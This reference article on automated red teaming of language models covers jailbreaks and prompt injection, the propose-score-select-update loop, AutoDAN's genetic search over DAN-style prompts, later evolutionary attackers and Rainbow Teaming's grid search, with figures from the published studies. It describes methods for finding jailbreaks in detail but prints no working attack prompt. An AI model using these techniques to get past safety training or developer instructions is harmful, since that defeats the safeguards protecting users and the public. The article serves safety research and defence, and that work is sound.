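# Automated Red Teaming of Language Models with Genetic Algorithms and Multi-Agent Attackers

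## What automated red teaming is and how it works

Automated red teaming is the use of computer programs to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail, on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they can fix the failure before someone else exploits it. The name goes back to American military exercises of the early 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and so did the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

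A red teaming exercise has a *target*, the model or system under attack; an *attacker*, which proposes inputs meant to make the target fail; and a *judge*, which decides whether each response counts as a failure. People can fill the last two roles, and at first they did. In automated red teaming, software (often another language model) does the attacker's job and usually the judge's as well.

The argument for automating red teaming is mainly that it can produce more examples of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced an attacker model of the same name, states that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and that they yield too few examples, with too little variety, to train a model to resist attacks. Whether automation is a good substitute depends on how the automated searches work, how the failures they find compare with those people find, and what a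 failure in a test shows about risk outside the test.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to reveal how a certain film ends. If the chatbot refuses to give the ending when asked directly but reveals it when asked to help write a sequel, the sequel request is a jailbreak. In real tests, the forbidden material is more serious, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

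In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* describes a mild version. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, suspected that chatbots had become biased against him after he wrote about a strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He put invisible white text on his personal website telling AI models to portray him favourably, and within days chatbots began praising him.

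*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Prompt injection becomes a bigger problem as models can do more things. A chatbot that only talks can at worst mislead its user, but an *agent*, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending emails or deleting files, can carry out the outsider's instructions. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the text of a web page it reads as one stream of words, and has no dependable way to tell which words are instructions.

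*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, also counts a user's own message as a prompt injection if it tries to override the developer's instructions. The paper calls this kind *direct* and the kind planted in third-party material *indirect*.

### From human attackers to language models

Automated red teaming replaces work that early studies gave to human attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team collected 38,961 attacks this way.

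The interface used twelve models, assigned at random. There were four types, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first type was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt with many examples of good behaviour. The third used *rejection sampling*: it generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which here meant training the model to produce replies that the same kind of scoring model rated highly.

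The scoring model's measurements showed that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any type. Rejection sampling gave the most resistant models overall, apparently because they tended to give evasive answers.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks successful. It is unclear how reliable this figure is, because people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. Ganguli and colleagues called this level of agreement "poor to fair".

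The human attackers also left gaps in coverage. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. The main platform paid per task, which rewarded speed, and some workers kept reusing one template. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic staff found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released dataset has no attacks of that type.

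A few months before that study appeared, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote test questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the bad answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted only with the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The team trained a smaller model to recognise offensive replies and used it as the classifier.

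The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%. The classifier rated only 2.3% of the questions offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries. Even a harmless question could draw an offensive reply, such as when the chatbot was asked which superpower it would like and chose invisibility so that it could spy on people.

Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the hit rate. They fed earlier questions back to the attacker as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. They also retrained the attacker on its successes, and finally used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, in this case a higher score from the judge. At its most aggressive setting, reinforcement learning drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept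 repeating one approach that worked. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model led to fewer hits but more variety, and at one setting the questions were about as difficult and as varied as the human-written ones.

The automated attacker could therefore match paid humans on those two measures, at least against a 2022 chatbot and with offensiveness as the only test. It also found different failures, since 37 of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often went with offensiveness never appeared in the human-written dataset. The method adapts easily. When the team changed the opening of the list to ask about phone numbers and used a simple text pattern as the judge, they found that 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, some of them real people's. The weak point is the judge, because failures it cannot recognise are not counted. Partly for this reason,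 Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing.

### The loop

Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) describe finding an attack as a search problem in their survey of the field, *Against The Achilles' Heel*. The goal is to find, among the vast number of possible prompts, some that make the model misbehave. Nearly all automated methods run this search as a loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps: propose, score, select and update.

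In a toy example, the target is a chatbot whose developer has told it never to name a colour. The attacker is a language model, and the judge is a short program that scores each reply 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for a hint (such as "the shade of a fire engine") and 1 for any word on a list of colours.

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes a few candidate prompts. One asks outright what colour a ripe tomato is, and another asks for a description of a sunset.
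2. **Score.** The target refuses the tomato question, which earns 0. It describes the sunset as glowing like embers, which earns half a point.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the sunset prompt and drops the other.
4. **Update.** The attacker receives the surviving prompt, the target's reply and the score, and uses them to write the next batch.

In the second round, one of the new prompts asks for a sunset over an orchard, with a list of the fruit on the trees. The target's list includes "orange", so the judge awards a full point and the search stops. Whether the target broke its rule is debatable, since it named a fruit, but the loop cannot detect this. The search favours whatever the judge rewards, so if the judge has a flaw, the search will sooner or later produce attacks that exploit it.

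The half point also matters because if the judge gave only 0 or 1, both prompts in the first round would have scored 0, and the program would have had no basis for choosing the sunset prompt over the other. DeepMind generated and scored its first half-million questions without any feedback. It then used the successful questions as examples for generating new ones.

Methods differ in how they carry out these steps. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of prompts and uses the score as *fitness*, which determines which prompts survive. It creates new candidates through *mutation*, which changes one prompt (for example, replacing a sunset with autumn leaves), and *crossover*, which combines parts of two. Each update produces a new generation. Mutation can mean swapping words at random, but a language model can also rewrite the prompt given the earlier scores, as in the genetic search that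 Nasr and colleagues built.

*Tree search* organizes prompts in a tree instead of a population. The attacker writes several variations on a prompt, the program discards those that score badly, and the attacker writes further variations on the rest.

Both of these methods leave the attacker unchanged and keep what the search has learned in the pool of surviving prompts. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker instead. The attacker model proposes prompts, the judge's score serves as the reward, and the update changes the model's parameters so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This takes more compute, but the attacker may carry what it has learned over to the next goal. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, with the target's reply and a score after each try, and ran 32 sessions for every test case.

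That scheme has no separate family for teams of agents, and arguably doesn't need one, because they divide the same steps among several models. One model might plan an approach, another write the messages, a third score the replies, and a fourth revise whatever failed. This division is most useful when an attack takes a whole conversation, because the attacker has to keep track of where the conversation is going.

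Human testers run the loop too, mostly in their heads. They write a prompt, read the reply, decide which idea was most promising and try again. They also bring abilities that are hard to reduce to a step in the loop. Nasr and colleagues, who used both automated attacks and human testers to get past 12 published defences, say people bring creativity and a grasp of context that automated methods often lack.

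### Access, budgets and success rates

How well a loop works depends on what the attacker can see. With *white-box* access, it can read the target's internal values and calculate how each small change to the prompt would shift the output. With *black-box* access, it can read only the output. In a useful middle case, the target also reveals the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An attacker testing the chatbot that avoids naming colours could then see that "red" was almost as probable as a refusal, which would show that the prompt was close to working.

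White-box access also allows attacks that choose each edit using gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Nasr and colleagues calculate that it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They consider gradient-based attacks still unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

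A *threat model* specifies who the attacker is, what they know and control, and what counts as success. The one that Wallace and colleagues used for prompt injection lets the attacker alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but not files that hold the user's standing instructions. The attacker may also query the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules, because an attacker in training will otherwise learn to succeed by editing things that no real outsider could change.

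The usual summary of a test is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i I(Q_i)$$

Here $D$ is the set of test prompts, and $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if the target complies with prompt $Q_i$ and 0 if it does not. The formula does not specify how to judge compliance. Some researchers look for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to decide.

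The success rate also depends heavily on whether one counts single attempts, prompts, goals or whole scenarios. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues plot the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds against the number of queries. The number of tries, queries or conversation turns the attacker may use on one goal is the *attempt budget*. If the colour-shy chatbot slips once in every 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate per attempt is 1%. If the attacker gets 100 independent attempts at each goal, the success rate per goal is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

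Even when the unit and the budget are fixed, the figure can vary between sessions because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) therefore suggests running a test several times and treating the result as a rough estimate.

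## AutoDAN: evolving attack prompts with a genetic algorithm

AutoDAN is a program from 2023 that writes jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Its main targets were small models of that year, and later systems have replaced most of its parts. It is still a good example of evolutionary search on prompts, because its published description covers every step and later evolutionary attackers are easiest to explain by what they changed.

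In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to combine the advantages of two existing kinds of jailbreak by having a program produce prompts that read like ordinary English. Internet users had already written readable prompts such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which asks a chatbot to play a character with no restrictions, but someone has to write each one, and it may stop working when the developer updates the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the white-box attack that tunes a string of tokens, needs no human writer, but its strings are mostly gibberish. A simple filter can catch them by measuring *perplexity*, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model.

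### How the search runs

AutoDAN starts from one human-written DAN prompt, which GPT-4 rewords many times to form the first population. The search should stay close to the original prompt because it has already worked against some model, but the population needs enough variety for selection to be possible.

The program then joins each candidate to a request that the target should refuse, and gives the pair a fitness score. A forbidden request has no single correct answer to compare the reply with, so Liu and colleagues score only how the reply would begin. They fix an agreeing phrase that repeats the request, and the fitness is the log-probability that the target opens with it. If the phrase consists of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the fitness of prompt $J$ with request $Q$ is

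$$S_J = \log P(r_1, \dots, r_k \mid J, Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid J, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

A log-probability is 0 when the phrase is certain and becomes more negative as the phrase becomes less likely. A score of −1 means a probability of about 37%, and −4 means about 2%. Two prompts that both end in a refusal can therefore get different scores.

To build the next generation, the program first copies the best 10% of prompts unchanged, a step called *elitism* that guarantees the best score never gets worse. To fill the remaining places, it draws parents at random, favouring those with high scores. Each pair of parents has a 50% chance of crossover, in which the program cuts both prompts between sentences at up to five points and flips a coin for each stretch to decide which child gets which parent's sentences. Finally, each child has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewords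 it. This takes more compute than swapping in random words, but it keeps the text fluent.

The simpler version of AutoDAN has only this one level, while the full version adds a second that works on single words. The program gives every word (apart from very common ones and names) the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round, so that one lucky round counts for less. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. If prompts with the word "orchard" score better than prompts with "garden", "orchard" spreads through the population. The score doesn't distinguish words that help from words that happen to appear in good prompts. The program makes five rounds of word changes for every round of sentence changes.

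The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the target's reply contains no phrases from a list of common refusals, such as "I'm sorry". AutoDAN then returns the prompt with the highest fitness.

### One selection step in numbers

The rule for drawing parents is a *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose four candidates are competing, with scores of −1, −2, −3 and −4.

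| Candidate | Score $S$ | $e^{S}$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.368 | 64% |
| B | −2 | 0.135 | 24% |
| C | −3 | 0.050 | 9% |
| D | −4 | 0.018 | 3% |

Since the score is a log-probability, $e^{S}$ is the probability that the target opens with the agreeing phrase. The rule picks parents in proportion to that probability, so A is about 20 times as likely as D to become a parent.

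The program then draws four parents independently. On average, between two and three of them will be copies of A, and in 88% of cases D won't appear at all. Any two parents have a 48% chance of being the same candidate, and crossover between identical prompts changes nothing. If the program draws three copies of A and one of B, then (leaving crossover and mutation aside) each draw in the next round has an 89% chance of picking a copy of A. The sentences that only C and D contained are gone unless a mutation recreates them, and mutations are rare. Within a few rounds, nearly every prompt in the population descends from A.

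Scores can also differ by much more than one point, because each score is a sum over all the tokens of a phrase. With only two candidates, one that scores five points higher is drawn more than 99% of the time.

Computer scientists call this *premature convergence*. The search settles on a prompt that beats similar prompts, though a very different one might have been better. Liu and colleagues saw signs of it in their one-level version, whose best score stopped improving while the two-level version's kept rising. The starting population makes the problem worse because its members are all rewordings of one prompt. Premature convergence may not matter to someone who wants a single working attack, but a red team usually wants to know the different ways a model can fail, and a population of near-copies is little more useful for that than one prompt. Grid-based diversity search, such as Rainbow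 Teaming, is a response to this problem.

A gentler selection rule can slow the takeover. In *tournament selection*, the program picks a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them as a parent, so only their ranking matters, not the size of the lead. With tournaments of two, A would win half the time, B a third of the time, C a sixth and D never. In *GAS-Leak-LLM*, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) compared tournaments of two and three when attacking Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. Tournaments of three, which apply stronger selection pressure, had a success rate of 17.0%, and tournaments of two had 14.6%, a small difference. The researchers did not report how varied the two populations were.

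### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset. They ran a separate search for each request, so the success rates below are shares of requests. The targets were three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Guanaco and the chat version of Llama 2, which was by far the hardest to attack. The paper's main metric counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. The table uses the paper's second metric, in which GPT-4 judges whether the reply is answering the request or refusing it.

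| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written DAN prompt | 33.8% | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 87.5% | 97.5% | 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, one level | 95.0% | 94.6% | 58.5% |
| AutoDAN, two levels | 91.7% | 93.7% | 65.6% |

AutoDAN clearly beat GCG on Llama 2, but GCG did slightly better on Guanaco. The word-level layer helped only on Llama 2. On the two easier models, the version without it did slightly better when judged by GPT-4, and the two versions were less than half a point apart when measured by refusal phrases.

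GPT-4 somewhat overcounts successful attacks. Liu and colleagues had five people judge 50 of Llama 2's replies to GCG attacks. GPT-4's verdict matched the majority's on 90% of the replies, and the refusal-phrase count matched it on 76%. But GPT-4 counted 24% of the replies as successes, while the people counted 14%.

AutoDAN's bigger advantage was its readable prompts. When a perplexity filter protected Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell to zero and AutoDAN's did not change. In a smaller test of 100 requests, another model paraphrased each prompt before it reached Vicuna. By the refusal-phrase count, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, because the paraphrase usually dropped the gibberish, while AutoDAN's fell from 97% to 68%.

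AutoDAN's readable prompts also transferred to other models better than GCG's, though mostly when they had been evolved on Llama 2. Those prompts worked for 70% of requests on Vicuna and 68% on Guanaco, compared with 13% and 12% for GCG's. Prompts evolved on the two weaker models worked on Llama 2 only about 7% of the time, not much better than the human-written original. The Llama 2 prompts succeeded on 73% of requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but on fewer than 1% of requests to GPT-4 by the refusal-phrase count. Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG's prompts fit one model's internals too closely, while a readable sentence that works on one model may exploit a flaw that others share.

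An independent comparison found weaker transfer. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, ran 17 attacks on the same 160 forbidden questions and also asked each question without an attack. AutoDAN succeeded on 98% of the questions with Vicuna, 58% with Llama 2 and 50% with Llama 3.1. But even without an attack, Llama 3.1 gave answers that counted as successes to 39% of the questions, partly because the set includes milder topics such as political campaigning. AutoDAN prompts evolved on Vicuna succeeded on an average of 51% of the questions across seven other models, compared with 39% for the plain questions. On Llama 3 and 3.1, the transferred prompts did worse than no attack.

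The same comparison casts some doubt on whether AutoDAN needed a genetic algorithm. An attack called LAA had a higher success rate than AutoDAN on all five models where Chu and colleagues tested both. LAA starts from a prompt template and makes random changes to a string at the end, without a population or crossover. Its template may explain much of its success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

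### Weak points of the design

AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but calculating its fitness requires the probability the target model assigns to a phrase it may never write, so Chu and colleagues class it as a white-box attack. Someone who sees only a chatbot's replies can't calculate the fitness. Liu and colleagues could therefore attack OpenAI's models only with prompts evolved on open models, which can work poorly, as the GPT-4 result shows.

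AutoDAN also depends on a human-written seed. To see how much the seed contributed, Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN up from a stripped-down version and measured each stage on Llama 2. The search succeeded on 28% of requests when it started from a plain instruction about as long as the DAN prompt and mutated it by synonym replacement. Starting from the DAN prompt raised this to 42%, rewording by GPT-4 raised it to 58%, and the word-level layer raised it to 66%. The seed helps, but the DAN prompt alone succeeded on only 3.5% of requests, so most of the success must come from the search.

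A more serious drawback of the seed is that the prompts evolved from it still resemble it. Chu and colleagues tested the attacks against Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that screens incoming prompts for jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of nearly all the attacks that start from human-written jailbreaks to about zero, while a tree search that starts without such a seed still succeeded 59% of the time. Perplexity filters miss AutoDAN's prompts because they are fluent, but a classifier that has learned what DAN prompts look like can recognise prompts evolved from them.

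The third weakness is that the fitness function rewards a prompt for getting an agreeing opening, regardless of what follows. Suppose the chatbot from the previous section, which must never name a colour, replies "Sure, here is the colour of a ripe tomato" and then says only that the colour is lovely. It has revealed nothing, but the prompt would still get full marks. Because the reply contains no refusal phrase, the search would also stop, and the paper's main metric would record a success.

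In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found that this happens often. They hand-labelled 800 replies from four models to GCG attacks, which aim for the same kind of opening. As the agreeing phrase became more probable, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete, off-topic and sarcastic answers took their place, and more than 80% of the attacks still failed. When the researchers wrote the agreeing phrase into the start of the reply themselves, which amounts to a perfect fitness score, the refusals disappeared but the share of truly harmful answers hardly rose. Newer models were especially likely to begin by agreeing and then give nothing useful.

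Zhu and colleagues also found that one fixed phrase suits some models badly. Llama 3, for example, rarely opens its replies with "Sure". When they chose openings to suit each model and favoured those that tend to lead to complete answers, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from about 15% to at least 70%. They did not test Liu and colleagues' algorithm (the "AutoDAN" in their paper is a different, gradient-based method), but it shares the goal that causes this flaw in GCG, so better search would not fix it.

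### What replaced each part

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023), which appeared at about the same time as AutoDAN, described a search that did not need white-box access. It scored the text of the target's reply. A separate model turned the reply and a desired reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the fitness was how closely the two lists matched. The search started from random tokens instead of a human-written jailbreak and looked for one string that would work on many requests.

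With the best of three similarity measures, the evolved strings succeeded on an average of 95.5% of held-out requests to Vicuna and 98.7% of those to Llama 2. Each search took between 50,000 and 150,000 queries, which a company running a chatbot would probably notice. The strings were gibberish again, as Lapid and colleagues acknowledge, so a perplexity filter might catch them. The search still optimized for a reply that opened by agreeing, and a reply counted as a success if it began with the right words and contained no refusal phrase. In one of the paper's examples of success, the request is about poisoning a water supply, and the target's reply gives advice on spraying garden pests.

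Genetic search has not achieved near-perfect scores on every newer model. *GAS-Leak-LLM* uses a similar black-box search and a stricter test of success, in which the reply must closely resemble the expected one. On Llama 3.2, Anifer and colleagues raised the success rate only from 6.0% to 17.8%. Strings built from meaningful sentences succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for random tokens, which supports AutoDAN's use of readable text.

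Later evolutionary frameworks changed the fitness function, the mutations and the stopping rule together. ForgeDAN (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still starts from a DAN-style prompt but changes it at the level of characters, words and sentences. It scores the target's reply by how close its meaning is to a harmful reference answer, and stops only when one classifier labels the reply as compliant and another labels it as harmful. On Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, ForgeDAN succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 11% for AutoDAN. Replacing only its fitness function with AutoDAN's reduced success on Gemma 2 to 6%. Replacing the two classifiers with a list of refusal phrases reduced success on another model, Qwen2.5, from 88% to 2%, presumably because the search stopped at replies that only looked like successes.

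These comparisons support the criticism of AutoDAN's fitness, but the size of the gap is doubtful. On Qwen2.5, Cheng and colleagues report that AutoDAN's prompts worked on 27% of the requests they were evolved for and on 63% of other requests. One would expect the opposite, so AutoDAN may not have been running properly in their tests. They also wrongly describe it as a black-box method.

A judge's score can also serve directly as the fitness, for defence as well as attack. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) evolves rules for adding text to incoming prompts and keeps those that lower a judge's 0-to-10 rating of how far the target complied with jailbreaks.

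All of these searches evolve prompts but leave the program that produces them unchanged. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) evolves that program. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) reads the results of the last round, proposes a possible reason why some attacks failed, and rewrites part of the attack code. A fixed testing program then runs the new code for five minutes. Three models from different companies judge the replies by majority vote, and the agent keeps its change only if the overall score went up. Attack success makes up 60% of that score. The rest rewards variety, novelty, and coverage of different topics and targets, which discourages the convergence that was a problem for AutoDAN. AutoRISE has no population or crossover, so it is closer to a researcher revising one design than to a genetic algorithm.

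Gautam and colleagues collected 200 of the successful prompts and tried them on five models that the search had not attacked, although GPT-5.2 had been one of its three judges. The average success rate was 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best of eight existing prompt collections. Most of the advantage came from two small models, GPT-4.1-mini (88%) and Phi-4-mini (65%). On Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, at least one older collection did better, and on GPT-5.2 the success rate was 3%. Prompts from a second run, developed against harder targets, succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, where no existing collection got above 1.4%. The two runs together cost $116.

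A test by Gautam and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that evolving the code helps. They compared three versions of the agent that differed in what they could change. Each version attacked GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds from the same starting program. Over the last 13 rounds, the success rate per attempt averaged 46% when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything.

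## Rainbow Teaming: searching for many different failures at once

A genetic algorithm that favours its highest scorers tends to fill its population with versions of one attack. *Quality-diversity search*, a kind of evolutionary search, tries to avoid this by looking for a set of strong solutions that differ from one another. In 2024, researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford introduced Rainbow Teaming, the first system to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. The models it attacked are now old, but several newer systems build on its design.

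### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Rainbow Teaming adapts an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In one of their examples, robot design, MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot of each height and weight, whereas an ordinary search would look only for the fastest robot overall. The user chooses a measure of performance and the features of interest, then divides each feature into intervals or categories. This produces a grid, called the *archive*, in which each cell holds the best solution found so far for that combination of features.

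If $f(x)$ is the fitness of a solution $x$ and $d(x)$ is the cell it belongs to, the goal is to find, for every cell $z$,

$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x) = z} f(x)$$

The program first generates some random solutions and puts each one in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution there (or crosses two solutions), and measures the fitness and features of the result. The features determine which cell the new solution belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, the program puts the new solution there. Otherwise, it discards the new solution.

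Suppose the grid for the chatbot that must never name a colour has two topics (food and weather) and two styles (direct question and story). The question about a ripe tomato scores 0 and is in the cell for direct questions about food. A story about a sunset scores 0.5 and is in the cell for weather stories. The program picks the sunset story and changes it into a story about an orchard, which scores 1 and fills the empty cell for food stories. The sunset story stays in the grid despite its lower score, because the program compares it only with other weather stories.

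Every occupied cell is also equally likely to supply the next parent. In the previous section's softmax example, the weakest of four candidates had a 3% chance of selection. If those four candidates were in different cells, each would have a 25% chance.

Mouret and Clune argue that searching all the cells together works better than searching them one at a time, because a good solution for one cell often comes from modifying the solution in another, as the orchard story came from the sunset. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They also note that a cell may stay empty because no solution exists for it (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight) or because the search failed to find one. For a red team, an empty or weak cell is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe there.

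### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a grid that crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, with ten attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspellings and historical scenarios. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters served as both the attacker, which rewrites prompts, and the judge. The search needs only black-box access to the target, and it started from prompts the attacker wrote, not from human-written jailbreaks.

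One iteration goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive, for example the one in the cell for criminal planning and role play.
2. It chooses a different cell as the destination, for example fraud and misspellings. The choice favours cells whose current prompts are weak. The measure of strength is the probability that the target's reply is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.
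3. The attacker rewrites the parent once for each feature. The first rewrite changes the subject to fraud, and the second adds misspellings.
4. The program drops the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's. It measures closeness with BLEU, a score originally designed for machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. About 24% of new prompts fail this check.
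5. The target replies to the new prompt.
6. The judge compares this reply with the reply that the destination cell's current prompt received, and decides which is more harmful. It doesn't see the prompts. It votes several times, with the order of the replies swapped, because language models can favour an answer for its position. If the new reply wins, the new prompt takes the cell.

Standard MAP-Elites creates a solution and then determines which cell it belongs in. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first, so they don't need a classifier to sort prompts, and the attacker can't neglect whole categories. However, nothing in the loop checks whether a prompt fits its cell. If the attacker doesn't use slang when instructed to, the prompt still goes into the slang column.

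Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare replies, although scoring each one separately would have been simpler. They chose comparisons partly because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the search can't detect a better one.

The Rainbow Teaming paper tested this with a version that replaced a prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the new reply a higher probability of being unsafe. This version did better than the original according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search, so it had overfitted to Llama Guard. Its scores also soon reached the maximum, after which it rarely updated the archive, while the original kept using comparisons to replace successful prompts with more harmful ones.

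### What the search found

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better, with at least 90% of prompts succeeding.

The 92% success rate covers only the prompts that hold a cell at the end of the run, each selected over many others. Each iteration processes a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run sends the target tens of thousands of prompts, or hundreds per cell. The rate therefore means that hundreds of attempts were nearly always enough to find a successful prompt for a cell. The success rate per attempt must have been much lower, at least early in the run. Each run also took a lot of computing, about two days on a large cluster.

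Two further experiments on Llama 2 compared the full method with simpler versions. One version ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other used the archive but kept each new prompt in its parent's cell, which amounts to 100 separate searches. The full method had a higher success rate than both, so reusing old prompts and moving them between cells both helped.

The same held when the researchers searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 would get wrong, using a grid of topic, question word and length. For example, when asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the model answered "USS Enterprise". The full method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

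The success rates depend on the judges' accuracy. Four of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of prompts and replies, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time on average. They agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time, nearly as often as with each other. Much of this agreement could be expected by chance, because the labellers counted about 70% of the attacks as successes, and two people who each did so at random would agree 58% of the time. On the kappa scale from the crowdworker study, 83% comes to roughly 0.6, somewhat better than the 0.49 that Ganguli and colleagues found for yes-or-no ratings.

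Automatic judges did worse in cybersecurity, a specialised field. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit insecure code or help with cyberattacks, the automatic evaluation counted every prompt as a success against all four targets. Human experts judged 92% to 94% of the prompts successful against the two smaller targets and 80% against the two larger ones.

Success rates also fell sharply when the goals were fixed in advance. Rainbow Teaming normally counts any unsafe reply as a success, so the search can drift towards whichever unsafe replies are easiest to elicit. For a test on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 specific harmful requests, the researchers generated ten prompts per request and allowed four replies to each prompt. The attack succeeded on 41 requests according to Llama Guard, but on only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, an earlier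 method in which a language model refines a prompt over several tries, did worse with the same attacker model, succeeding on 11 requests according to Llama Guard and 1 according to the benchmark's classifier.

About half of the successful prompts transferred to other models, though the rate varied widely between pairs of models. As with AutoDAN, prompts found on a resistant model worked better on weak models than the reverse. Prompts found on Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while those found on Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. Prompts found on Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

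### Training the target on the prompts

A large, varied set of attacks is useful for training as well as testing. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They paired 1,200 of these with safe refusals written by a larger model, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the pairs, and tested it on the other 300. The attacks' success rate on those 300, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

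Then they ran Rainbow Teaming again from the start on the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

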